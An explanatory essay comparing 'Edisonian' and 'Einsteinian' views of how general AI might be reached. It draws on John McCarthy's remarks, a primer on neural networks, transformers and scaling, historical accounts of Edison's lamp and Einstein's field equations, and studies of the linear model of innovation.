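# Edisonian and Einsteinian Views of AI Progress: Does General AI Need a New Theory or Better Engineering?

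## The two views and the four questions inside them

People who agree that general AI is possible disagree about what is needed to build it. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, though authors set different thresholds. The Edisonian view is that it will come from refining known methods through trial and measurement, much as Thomas Edison, in the popular story, made a working electric light by testing one material after another. The Einsteinian view is that it requires a fundamental idea or theory that nobody yet has, much as physics needed Albert Einstein's new theory to explain gravity better. Someone who expects refinement can extrapolate from recent progress and will want to pay for computers and engineers, while someone who thinks an idea is missing cannot predict when it will arrive and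 has a reason to fund work that looks nothing like current products.

The two names are convenient labels with no identifiable author, and the disagreement is older than they are. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* describes an early split among AI researchers between "neats" and "scruffies". The neats, of whom John McCarthy is the usual example, wanted to base programs on formal principles such as those of logic. Scruffies would combine whatever mechanisms worked, and the usual example is Marvin Minsky. Yet Minsky also complained that the field was neglecting its deepest long-range goals, so he could favor improvised methods without being satisfied with the existing ones.

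### McCarthy's recipe

McCarthy (1927–2011) coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 and later founded Stanford's AI laboratory. He also gave the best-known one-line estimate of what the field lacks. Its fullest version lists 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's budget. James Clerk Maxwell was a theorist who put electricity and magnetism into equations. Michael Faraday, whose discoveries Maxwell worked from, was an experimenter with little mathematics. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The figures are a joke, but the estimate is both Edisonian and Einsteinian, because it combines 3.7 theorists with five experimenters and a huge engineering budget.

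The quotation is famous, but its wording and date are uncertain. The version with all four names comes from BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, which dates it to 1978, gives no source, and reads like a translation from Spanish. Markoff (2011), in the *New York Times* obituary of McCarthy, gives a shorter, undated version: "1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth the resources of the Manhattan Project". This version omits the Maxwells and Faradays, and therefore the experimenters, but still includes both theory and organised engineering.

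There is also reason to doubt that McCarthy made the remark as a resigned farewell to his purist ambitions near the end of his research career, as BBVA OpenMind presents it. In 1989 he was still running a research group on formal reasoning, and in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989) he called himself "a theorist to this very day". Markoff's account in the obituary is more plausible. He writes that the Stanford laboratory set out in the 1960s to build a working AI system within a decade, and that McCarthy gained a healthy respect for the difficulty years later.

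A firmer record of McCarthy's thinking is an interview that Johnson (1984) reported in *Thinking About Thinking* from the annual convention of American AI researchers. McCarthy allowed that AI might be a problem one brilliant person could solve, in which case "all we lack is one Einstein". He thought long, slow progress was more likely, and called AI "one of the difficult sciences like genetics". Johnson notes that about a century passed between Gregor Mendel's plant experiments and the discovery of the structure of DNA.

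McCarthy's view had changed little by 2007. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said that human-level AI "requires new ideas" and that nobody can know when someone will come up with one. In a Q&A for lay readers that he revised the same year, McCarthy (2007) wrote that most AI researchers also believed new fundamental ideas were required. He based this on his impression of his colleagues, not a survey, but it suggests that the Einsteinian answer was the usual one shortly before neural networks began to succeed on a large scale.

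### What counts as general AI

Whether known methods are enough to build general AI depends on how it is defined, and definitions differ. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects the prominent ones. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Google (2025) set the bar slightly lower, at AI that is at least as capable as humans at *most* cognitive tasks.

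François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what was built into it and how much experience it has had. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence even more broadly, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they included every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

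Goldfeder and colleagues sort these definitions by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by the range of tasks: anything at all, anything important, or only what humans can do. The difference between doing and learning matters to the dispute between Edisonians and Einsteinians. Suppose a company trains a system on examples of nearly every kind of paid office work until it does that work better than the staff, but the system needs ten thousand rounds to learn an unfamiliar card game that a child picks up in five. It would go a long way towards meeting OpenAI's definition but fail Chollet's. An Edisonian and an Einsteinian could both describe this system correctly and still disagree about whether known methods had delivered general AI. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some writers already claim general AI has arrived.

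Goldfeder and colleagues think the word "general" is a mistake, because human intelligence is itself specialised. Magnus Carlsen plays chess brilliantly by human standards but badly by the standards of ordinary chess software, and people misjudge him because they share his limits. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the way a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They have a point about the word, but the dispute between the two views doesn't depend on it. McCarthy told Johnson that the goal was "computer programs that can do anything intellectual that human beings can". Such a program would be just as momentous if human abilities turned out to be narrow.

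### How present systems are made

"Known methods" means training neural networks on large data sets and by reinforcement learning, with whatever refinements are in use at the date under discussion.

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. With that replacement and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The weights w and constants b are the network's **parameters**, and large networks have many billions of them.

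These values come from **training**, not from anyone choosing them by hand. A training program starts with random values, runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error. It moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to the next example. If training goes well, after enough rounds the network gives good answers on examples that were not in the training data.

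A **language model** is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In training, the error on each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The error is about 1.39 when p is 0.25, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 1. The right answer is always the next word in the text, so developers can train on enormous quantities of ordinary writing without paying anyone to label it.

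Most leading language models use some version of a network design called the **transformer**. Its main operation is attention. For each word in a passage, the network scores the words before it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those words in proportion to their weights. When the network processes "it" in the sentence "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," a large weight on "trophy" brings in the information needed to determine what "it" means. Older language designs processed text one word at a time, but a transformer in training processes all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

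Developers use **reinforcement learning** when there is no single right answer to copy but a person or program can score the result. The system makes an attempt and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers first used it with great success on games and now also apply it to language models, with scores from human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests.

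**Compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each piece of text. Training a model with one billion parameters on twenty billion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. **Scaling** means improving a model by giving it more compute, data and parameters without changing its basic design. It is the purest form of the Edisonian programme, which also includes better training data, better scoring and many small changes to the network.

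Many descriptions of these methods understate what they have achieved. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, carrying out long sequences of actions on a computer with little supervision, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. They are still uneven and can show weaknesses in open-ended work that requires judgement about what matters. But an argument that known methods are not enough can no longer rest on the claim that such systems only repeat their training data or cannot produce new mathematics.

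### Theories and regularities

The Einsteinian view is often stated as a demand for a theory, while the Edisonian view relies heavily on measured trends. A **theory** is a set of principles from which we can derive what will happen in untried cases. An **empirical regularity** is a measured pattern that predicts well within its range but that nobody has derived from principles.

Suppose, for example, that a cookbook gives a roasting time for meat of 40 minutes per kilogram plus 20 minutes, and that its author has tested this rule on joints between one and three kilograms. A two-kilogram joint would take 100 minutes. The rule is an empirical regularity, and it is good enough for a family dinner. For a sixteen-kilogram joint of the same shape, the rule gives 660 minutes, or eleven hours.

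The theory of heat conduction gives a different answer. The time that heat takes to reach the centre grows with the square of the thickness. A joint of the same shape and eight times the weight is twice as thick, so it needs four times the cooking time, or 400 minutes. The cook who trusts the rule leaves the meat in the oven for more than four hours too long. The theory still depends on measurement, since somebody had to time the small joint to get the 100 minutes. But it gives a reason to trust a prediction well outside the range of the tests, and it shows where the rule will fail.

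Scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, are like the cookbook rule in that researchers found them by training many models and fitting curves to the results. People can make very large and successful bets on such laws. But the laws are less useful for judging how far beyond the tested range they will hold, or what a given error on next-word prediction implies about an ability that nobody has yet measured.

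### The four questions

Each of the two names bundles together answers to four separate questions.

| Question | Edisonian answer | Einsteinian answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficiency:** are known methods enough? | Yes, with refinement | No, something fundamental is missing |
| **Source:** will what is missing come from theory or experiment? | Experiment | Theory |
| **Size:** a few large advances or many small ones? | Many small ones | One or a few large ones |
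| **Understanding:** must people explain intelligence before they can build it? | No | Yes, at least in outline |

The answer to the *sufficiency* question, whether known methods are enough, may change from year to year, because researchers in 2026 know several methods that they did not know in 2016. It also depends on where one draws the line between a refinement and a new idea, and people draw it in different places. Not everyone chooses between the two views. Google DeepMind (2026) considers both scaling and "paradigm shifts", as separate pathways, in a report on how AI might develop after it reaches the human level.

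*Source* concerns how people will find the next advance, whatever it turns out to be. An Edisonian expects them to try many changes and keep those that improve measured results. An Einsteinian expects somebody to work out from principles what the change should be before building it.

*Size* is easy to confuse with sufficiency. Many small improvements can add up to something that no one would recognise as the original method, and a single large advance may come from within an existing research programme. "Large" is also ambiguous, since a tiny change in design can have enormous effects.

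The question of *understanding* goes back to two aims that AI has had for most of its history: to explain intelligence and to build machines that have it. Many of the founders assumed that the explanation would come first or that the two would arrive together. McCarthy, the field's most prominent "neat", spent his career pursuing both through a system of formal logic for common-sense knowledge. In the Computer History Museum interview, he called logic as inevitable for AI as calculus is for physical systems. In a set of lecture slides, he wrote that if the logical approach reached human-level AI, people would have learned how to represent the information that is available for achieving goals. But he conceded that a learning or evolutionary system might reach the same level of performance "without the understanding".

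Four questions with two answers each allow sixteen combinations, and the Edisonian and Einsteinian views are two of them. Some of the other fourteen are odd, but sensible people hold several of them.

### Where the answers come apart

The transformer is a good test because present language models depend heavily on it. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published the design in 2017 in a paper on machine translation. Other researchers had already added attention to translation networks as an aid. Vaswani and his colleagues kept the attention and removed the parts that processed sentences word by word, because working in sequence was slow and information had to pass through many steps between distant words. But they had no theory from which to derive that the new design would translate better, let alone that it would become the basis of general-purpose AI.

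"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, settled many of the design's details by experiment. A transformer runs several copies of the attention operation, called heads, in parallel. In the paper's tests, eight heads did better than either one or thirty-two. The paper also divided the attention scores by a certain factor to keep training stable, and introduced its explanation of why this helped with the words "we suspect".

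The transformer is Edisonian on source and understanding. Judged from 2016, it favours the Einsteinian view on sufficiency, because the methods known that year did not include it. It is hard to say whether the older designs would have achieved the same results with far more compute, since hardly anyone has tested this. Its size could be read either way, because it was a modest rearrangement of existing parts with very large consequences. Neither name fits the transformer cleanly, because it was a new idea that nobody derived from a theory.

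The example also shows how both sides can truthfully cite the same event as support. A researcher who said in 2016 that an idea was missing could point to the transformer in 2020 and claim to have been right. But by then the transformer was a known method, so an Edisonian could point to the progress that followed as proof that known methods were enough. The only way to prevent this is to fix the date of the claim and say in advance which changes would count as new ideas.

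McCarthy combined the two views in another way. He held that human-level AI needed new ideas, which is the Einsteinian answer on sufficiency. But when his interviewer at the Computer History Museum asked what a new graduate student should work on, he put representing particular areas of common-sense knowledge ahead of new general theories, for the time being. One of his examples was a problem from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Two people are planning a birthday present for a third, who must not find out what it is, and the student has to formally write down all the facts involved. The planners must not discuss the present in front of the third person or leave it lying around, for example, and there ought to be a general notion of secrecy behind these facts. Asked how many such areas researchers would have to work through before they made progress on common sense as a whole, McCarthy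 said twenty. He added that somebody who looked at even ten might see that there were really only three and put them together, so that the general theory would come after the particular cases and be drawn from them.

His prediction in the same interview that no learning program would learn about secrecy from experience has held up less well. Language models now discuss surprise parties and secrets without difficulty. His defenders could reply that the models were trained on text in which people had already written down what they know about secrets, which is not quite the experience he had in mind. Even so, a method he thought too limited has made substantial progress on a problem he considered central.

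There are good reasons to believe both that an idea is missing and that experiment will find it. Sufficiency concerns which ideas general AI requires, while source concerns how researchers will find any that are missing. Researchers can test a change to a neural network without knowing why it might work, as long as they have a way to try it and a measurement to compare. Both have become easier to get as computers have improved. A surprising experimental result may also prompt theorists to look for an explanation.

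How far this hope is justified depends on what the missing idea is like. If a crude first version improves the measurements a little, people who try many variations will probably notice it and develop it into the full idea. Attention developed this way, first as an addition to an older design and later as the central part of a new one. If the idea brings no gain until all its parts are in place, or makes results worse at first, a search that keeps only what improves the score will miss it, and someone will have to believe in it for other reasons until the measurements support it.

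## How Edison and Einstein actually worked

Edison used a good deal of theory and Einstein did a good deal of searching, although the popular story credits Edison only with search and Einstein only with theory. Historians can check that story because both men left working papers. Edison's archive in West Orange, New Jersey, holds about three and a half million pages, and a small brown notebook with Einstein's private calculations from 1912 and 1913 turned up among his papers after he died in 1955.

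### The platinum lamp and its regulators

Edison took up electric lighting in September 1878, when he was thirty-one and already famous for the phonograph. Cities had begun to use arc lights, which make a continuous spark between two pieces of carbon, but these were too bright for homes. One arc light could give 4,000 candlepower, compared with ten or twenty for a gas lamp. A home lamp had to be incandescent, which means that a current heats a thin piece of material until it glows. Inventors had tried for forty years to make one that lasted. Those who used platinum, which did not burn, found that it melted if it got slightly too hot. Carbon could stand the heat, but it burned up because nobody could keep enough air away from it.

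Edison began his work on the electric lamp with platinum. Paul Israel, the historian who directs the Thomas A. Edison Papers at Rutgers University, explains that Edison thought of the lamp as a kind of telegraph instrument. He therefore gave it a regulator, an electromechanical switch that diverted the current whenever the platinum came close to melting. After a few days of experiments, he announced that he had "struck a bonanza". His staff then built dozens of regulators, according to Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, but every lamp flickered badly, broke, melted or gave too little light. At this stage, Edison had hardly looked into what earlier inventors had tried.

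That autumn he was extending a device he already understood, and the analogy misled him. He was neither testing one material after another nor applying a theory.

In November Edison's financial backers persuaded him to hire Francis Upton, a young physicist who had studied at Princeton and in Germany. Edison's team then started again by reading old patents, analysing rival lamps and subscribing to gaslight industry journals.

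### Why the lamp needed a high resistance

Edison wanted customers to be able to turn each lamp on and off separately, as they could with gas. That meant wiring the lamps in parallel, so that each one drew its own current from the main conductors. He then had to work out how much current each lamp should draw.

A lamp's power is its voltage multiplied by its current (P = VI), and its resistance is its voltage divided by its current (R = V/I). A 100-watt lamp can therefore run at many combinations of voltage and current, such as 100 volts and 1 ampere, with a resistance of 100 ohms, or 10 volts and 10 amperes, with a resistance of 1 ohm.

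The two lamps need wires of very different thickness. A wire of resistance r that carries a current I wastes I²r watts as heat. If the wires to the lamp have a resistance of 2 ohms, they waste 2 watts at 1 ampere and 200 watts at 10 amperes, which is twice as much as the lamp itself uses. To cut the waste to 2 watts at 10 amperes, the wires' resistance would have to fall to 0.02 ohms. A wire's resistance is inversely proportional to its cross-section, so the 1-ohm lamp needs wires with 100 times the cross-section, and therefore 100 times as much copper. Copper was expensive, and Edison meant to compete with gas on price.

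These round numbers are close to the historical ones. In late November 1878, Edison's assistant Charles Batchelor copied a drawing of a rival lamp and marked its resistance as 1 ohm. He noted that its low resistance would require "enormous large conductors."

The date of that note matters because some later accounts made Upton the key member of the team because of his advanced physics. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Conceiving the System* traces Edison's preference for high-resistance lamps in parallel circuits back to November 1877, and finds that the laboratory clearly understood the saving in copper a year later. A page of calculations relating lamp resistance to distribution, dated 7 December 1878 by the Thomas A. Edison Papers, also predates Upton's arrival on 15 December. The editors' notes on Upton's early calculations record that high- and low-resistance lamps were among the first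 problems Edison set him. Edison thus posed the question before Upton worked out the details. The underlying physics, Ohm's law, had been in print for half a century, and other inventors could have done the same calculation.

Edison knew from this deduction what resistance to aim for, but not how to get it. Aiming for a high resistance also made his immediate problem harder. Platinum conducts well, so only a long, very thin wire of it has a high resistance, and spirals of such wire kept breaking when they glowed.

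### Thread, cardboard and bamboo

Israel writes that early in 1879 Edison began to study hot metal under a microscope instead of building more prototypes. He concluded that platinum absorbed gases as it was heated, and that the problem was less the metal than its surroundings. He hired a skilled glassblower, and together they improved the vacuum pumps until platinum lamps lasted without a regulator. But platinum was still too expensive and its resistance too low.

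In October Edison turned to carbon. His laboratory already made carbon buttons for telephones out of lamp soot, and he thought he could roll this material into a wire and coil it as he had coiled platinum, but the coils broke. On the night of 21–22 October his staff tried a short piece of carbonised cotton thread instead. It had a resistance of about 100 ohms and burned for fourteen and a half hours. American Heritage's *Edison and His Team Create Light Bulb* reports that the thread glowed from half past one in the morning until three in the afternoon, and then for another hour at higher power before it broke. Electric companies later celebrated a lamp that had burned for forty hours, but Invention & Technology finds no trace of it in the laboratory's records.

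Other inventors had given up on carbon because it burned. It survived in Edison's lamps because he had a much better vacuum, which he had developed to keep platinum filaments from failing.

The great search through thousands of materials came only after this. The staff soon found that cardboard made more reliable filaments than thread, and used it for a public demonstration at New Year. They then looked for a filament that would last long enough to sell. Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison, tinkerer* (2023) quotes a biographer's list of the plants they carbonised, which includes maple, cinnamon bark, pomegranate peel, coconut fibre and jute boiled in maple syrup. Edison rejected more than six thousand specimens before he settled on bamboo, which gave lamps that burned for hundreds of hours. Works in Progress places this search in the summer of 1879, but Israel's date of 1880 makes more sense,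 since the laboratory was still struggling with platinum then. When the search began, Edison had already fixed the resistance, the vacuum and the choice of carbon, and was looking for the best plant to carbonise.

### Hunt and try

The historian Thomas Hughes, in his 1977 essay *Edison's Method*, called this kind of search "hunt and try". On his account, Edison used it often, but systematically, and only where there was no theory for choosing among the candidates. In another example, Edison's team tried hundreds of substances for the carbon telephone transmitter, because no chemist at the time could have said which form of carbon would have the right electrical properties. Hughes also stressed that Edison invented whole systems. He designed the lamp together with the generators, cables and meters, and compared the cost of the whole system with the price of gas.

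This account can make Edison sound like the head of a modern research department. Robert Friedel and Paul Israel object to that picture as strongly as they do to the legend of the tireless tinkerer. In *History and Invention*, the introduction to their history of the lamp, they write that Edison started out with too much confidence and "a few half-baked ideas", and that science and method counted for less. The months he lost on regulators support this view. Hughes's description fits Edison's work in 1879 and 1880 much better than his work in the first autumn.

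The best-known complaint about Edison's method comes from the electrical inventor Nikola Tesla, who spoke to a newspaper in October 1931, just after Edison's death. According to *Tesla Says Edison Was an Empiricist*, Tesla Universe's transcript of the report, Tesla said that Edison, looking for a needle in a haystack, would examine straw after straw without stopping to think where the needle was likely to be. He thought "a little theory and calculation" would have saved Edison 90 per cent of the work.

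Tesla knew Edison well, but he only came to work for him in 1884, on motors and generators, so he saw none of the work on the lamp. Edison did do a little calculation for the lamp, and it gave him his advantage over his rivals. No calculation available in 1880 would have picked out bamboo for the filament. Tesla's complaint is partly fair about the regulators, where a few weeks of reading might have saved a season of building. But people with more theory than Edison misjudged the lamp. Henry Morton, the president of the Stevens Institute of Technology, called it a "conspicuous failure" and thought that anyone who knew the subject could see that adding more lamps meant huge losses.

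### The etheric force

Edison did much worse when he had no theory to explain what he saw. In November 1875, he and his assistants were testing a telegraph that used rapid vibrations when they saw sparks in a relay next to the vibrating part. They soon got sparks several feet away with no wire in between. Edison believed the sparks carried no electric charge. He told the press he had found "a true unknown force", which he called the etheric force, and hoped it would let telegraph companies lay Atlantic cables without insulation.

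The editors of the Thomas A. Edison Papers identify the effect as high-frequency electromagnetic waves, or radio waves. James Clerk Maxwell had predicted such waves from his equations in 1864, and Heinrich Hertz demonstrated them in the late 1880s, but Edison did not connect his sparks with Maxwell's theory. Two Philadelphia schoolteachers, Elihu Thomson and Edwin Houston, showed in careful experiments that the sparks did carry charge, and concluded that they came from ordinary electromagnetic induction. Edison sent signals twenty or thirty feet before his main backer, Western Union, pressed him to work on something more profitable. In 1885 he applied for a patent on wireless telegraphy, but he never developed it and later sold the rights to Guglielmo Marconi. Wills (2019), in *Scientific Failure*, blames this neglect on the embarrassing controversy ten years earlier.

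Money and pride were therefore part of the trouble, along with the lack of a theory. The right theory was already in print, but that was not enough. Silvanus Thompson, a British physicist, experimented with the etheric force in 1876 and also attributed it to induction. Still, theory helped Edison with the lamp, because Ohm's law gave him a number to aim at and he could tell whether each new filament brought him closer. With the sparks he did not know what to measure, so his skill at varying and testing was of little help.

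### Einstein's notebook

Einstein worked on gravity from 1907 to 1915. By the late summer of 1912 he had his central idea, that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Ten numbers at each point, together called the metric, describe this geometry. He still needed the field equations, which state how matter determines the metric. One side of the equations was fairly clear. It was a table, written T, of the energy, momentum and stresses of matter at each point. The other side had to be a quantity built from the metric, and Einstein used the notebook to search for it.

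Einstein had several ways to test candidate equations for gravity. In weak, unchanging fields, they had to agree with Newton's law of gravity, which worked very well for the planets, and they had to conserve energy and momentum. He also wanted the equations to keep their form in as many coordinate systems as possible, including rotating ones, so that the outward push a rider feels on a merry-go-round would count as a kind of gravity.

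John Norton, a historian of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has gone through Einstein's notebook page by page. Einstein started with elementary methods and made slow progress. Then the name of his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, appears beside a formula for the Riemann tensor, the standard mathematical measure of curvature. Einstein used it to derive a simpler quantity, now called the Ricci tensor, which was very promising but contained four terms of the highest order, where Newton's theory has only one. He wrote beside the other three that they "should vanish".

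They do vanish in suitable coordinates. Einstein found such coordinates and noted that the result was certain. A few pages later he tried them on an unchanging gravitational field, and they seemed to fail. Norton points to a mistake on that page that may have been responsible. Einstein assumed that in a weak, unchanging field only one of the ten numbers varies from place to place, but others do too.

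He then split the Ricci tensor in two and tried one half, which he labelled the presumed gravitation tensor. This gave equations very close to the final ones, but he dropped them too. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a different set, now called the "Entwurf" equations after the German word for "draft" in the paper's title. These had no clear geometric meaning and held in only a limited range of coordinate systems. Einstein defended them for more than two years.

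Historians disagree about why Einstein gave up the near-correct equations. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, argue that he misunderstood what a choice of coordinates was. A modern physicist picks whichever coordinates suit the problem. Einstein thought a single choice had to serve for every problem, so he built it into the theory and permanently removed the unwanted terms. The remaining equations no longer worked for a rotating system. Norton, who holds a minority view, thinks that Einstein did regard the choice as free but mistakenly treated coordinate systems as if they were physically real. On both accounts, no experiment had counted against the equations, and Einstein rejected them because of an error in his own reasoning.

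### The return in November 1915

The Entwurf theory fell apart in the autumn of 1915. In September Einstein found that its equations failed for rotation after all, and in October he found a flaw in his argument that they were the only possible ones. He also knew that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem. On 4 November he presented new equations to the Prussian Academy in Berlin:

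Rᵢₘ = −κTᵢₘ

Here R is the half of the Ricci tensor that he had tried three years before, κ is a constant proportional to Newton's constant of gravitation, and the small letters label the entries of each table. Over the next three weeks he corrected these equations twice. He also showed that the theory accounted for a drift of 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. On 25 November he arrived at the final form:

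Gᵢₘ = −κ(Tᵢₘ − ½gᵢₘT)

G is the whole Ricci tensor, g is the metric, and the T without small letters is a single number calculated from the table.

In later life Einstein insisted that only a purely formal, mathematical principle could have led him to these equations. Janssen and Renn think this is highly misleading. On their reading, the Entwurf theory served as a scaffold. Einstein had built a body of mathematics around it, modelled on the theory of electromagnetism, that tied the field equations to the conservation of energy and momentum. In 1915 he changed one component, his definition of the gravitational field, from a single term to a sum of three. Putting the new definition into the old framework gave him the equations he had abandoned in the notebook, and this time he knew how to reconcile them with energy conservation. He told a colleague that the new definition was the key to the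 solution.

Norton has defended a rival account in which Einstein went back to the Riemann tensor first, for the mathematical reasons he gave, and found the physical derivation afterwards. Janssen and Renn concede that no surviving document settles the order. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Norton also thinks that physical requirements tightly constrained the mathematics.

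Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, shows this with the principle of equivalence, which Einstein called the happiest thought of his life. The principle says that uniform acceleration has the same effects as a uniform gravitational field, so a person in a closed box cannot tell which of the two presses them to the floor. In 1912 the principle led Einstein to an equation that violated the conservation of momentum. He kept conservation and restricted the principle to infinitely small regions. In his Entwurf theory of 1913 the principle failed completely, and Einstein avoided discussing the failure in detail.

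Meanwhile Einstein had turned conservation into a working method. He started with the one term that Newton's theory supplied and added whatever others he needed to make energy and momentum balance. Textbooks still use a version of this argument to derive his equations. The grand principles held up less well, and he eventually abandoned one of them, Mach's principle, the idea that a body's inertia comes from all the other masses in the universe. He succeeded by refusing to give up a set of old, well-tested laws.

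Einstein wrongly remembered that the mathematical method had worked in 1915, so he spent the second half of his career using it to look for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, which he never found.

### The clocks of Bern

Technology may have guided Einstein's work on time, even if established physics guided his later work on gravity. His special theory of relativity, which he published in 1905 while working at the Swiss patent office in Bern, holds that two distant events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another who is moving relative to the first. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, argued in *Einstein's Clocks, Poincaré's Maps* (2003) that the job and the theory were connected. Railways, telegraph companies and mapmakers were trying to synchronise distant clocks with electrical signals, and the Bern office approved fourteen patents for such systems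 in 1904 alone. Einstein's 1905 paper begins by defining time using clocks synchronised with light signals. Galison wrote that Einstein built his theory "out of a material world of synchronized clocks".

Martínez (2004), in *Material History and Imaginary Clocks*, finds too little evidence for this. In decades of talking about the origins of relativity, Einstein credited the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach, but neither he nor his colleagues ever mentioned timing technology. Galison's most vivid evidence is a scene of Einstein explaining his discovery to his friend Michele Besso while pointing at two clock towers. Martínez traces it to a story that another colleague, Josef Sauter, told in 1955, when he was 84. Sauter said only that Einstein had asked him to suppose there were clocks on the two towers, and did not mention Besso.

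Martínez also objects that the engineers' ideas about time differed from Einstein's. Engineers who synchronised clocks never doubted that there was a true time, and they tried to match it as closely as they could. The mathematician Henri Poincaré saw that synchronising distant clocks by signal requires knowing the signal's speed, but measuring that speed requires clocks that are already synchronised. Einstein went further and concluded that observers in relative motion can disagree about which events happen at the same time, which does not follow from anything in a network of station clocks.

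Physics World's *Railways and the roots of relativity* notes that Galison avoids claiming causation outright. His case is stronger for Poincaré, who sat on the French Bureau of Longitude, dealt with timekeeping there from 1894, and only afterwards wrote about time in philosophy and physics. Einstein probably knew Poincaré's work, so the engineers' procedures may have reached him through a theorist's paper. That influence on one part of the theory is plausible, but a direct influence from the patent office remains a guess.

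### Where the contrast holds

Both men searched, and both relied on laws that others had established, but those laws stopped helping them at different points. Edison used Ohm's law and the price of copper to work out how the lamp had to behave in a circuit, but nobody could calculate how a carbonised plant fibre would behave at white heat, so he had to test fibres one after another. Einstein could rule out nearly every candidate by requiring conservation of energy and agreement with Newton, and he could test on paper the few that remained.

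Each of them also succeeded with something that had already failed. Carbon had failed because there was air in the bulb, and the equations in Einstein's notebook had failed because he misunderstood coordinates. Either man would have missed the answer if he had permanently ruled out whatever failed its first test. Edison made carbon work by improving a vacuum pump, while Einstein had to find a mistake in his own thinking, which took him nearly three years.

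Edison and Einstein also ended up with different kinds of knowledge. Edison knew that bamboo lasted longer than cardboard, but he could not use this to predict how the next fibre would perform. Einstein could calculate the orbit of Mercury without adjusting his equations to fit it. The historical evidence supports this difference better than the rest of the contrast. People who cite Edison to show that AI can advance without theory are relying on the search for bamboo, which came after a calculation had set the target. The claim that Einstein's breakthrough came from pure thought rests on his later account of his work in 1915, which his working papers do not support.

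## Whether invention follows theory: what historians of technology found

Edison used Ohm's law to set a target for his lamp and ran thousands of trials to meet it. Historians of technology have asked whether inventors usually combine theory and trial as he did, start from a scientific theory, or work without one. Their findings are mainly relevant to two of the four questions, those about source and understanding.

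### The linear model

In the **linear model** of innovation, scientists make discoveries in basic research, other people find applications for them, and engineers turn these into products. Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* quotes an early version from the second annual report of the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much basic research, in which the agency wrote that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding". The agency warned that without basic research, technology would shrink to minor refinements of obsolete processes. This model is close to the Einsteinian view of AI.

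It is unclear who first held the model. Many writers attribute it to Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research in the Second World War and argued for public funding of science in a famous 1945 report. But the historian Benoît Godin notes in *The Linear Model of Innovation* that nobody had ever documented its source. In a sequel, *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)* (2013), he gives much of the credit to Maurice Holland, who promoted industrial research laboratories and turned a common but loose argument into a theory. Backhouse and Maas show that different models of science clashed even within one of the committees that prepared material for Bush's report.

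The British historian David Edgerton went further in a 2004 essay called "The linear model did not exist". He argued that hardly any serious writer on innovation had believed in the model, and that academics had built it up mainly to attack it. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3873* (2022) reprints one such attack from 1991, in which the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg declares the model dead and "economically naive". In a magazine column, Edgerton added that the model survives in the histories people tell, although no academic would defend it. He is probably right about scholars, but a funding agency did print the model in its annual report, and money depended on whether the model was true.

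### Two attempts to count

In 1965 the US Defense Department began studying what it had gained from the roughly 10 billion dollars it spent on research between 1945 and 1963. *Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers twenty weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of military and civilian engineers compared each one with its predecessor to identify what was new. They asked the designers where each novelty had come from, then asked the people the designers named, and so on back to the originator. Each time they found that someone had come up with a new idea and tested it, they recorded an "event".

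They described 710 events and classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly all the science was "directed", meaning the researchers were working on a problem somebody needed to solve. Undirected science, which people do to extend knowledge, accounted for two events, or 0.3 per cent of the total.

The teams also found that no weapon owed its improvement to just one or two ideas. The new howitzer, the simplest case, took five to seven events, and the step from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about fifty. This favours the Edisonian view that progress comes from many small advances, but the choice of cases made that result likely, because upgrading an existing weapon rarely requires a revolutionary idea. According to the report, the first atomic bomb would not have fit this pattern.

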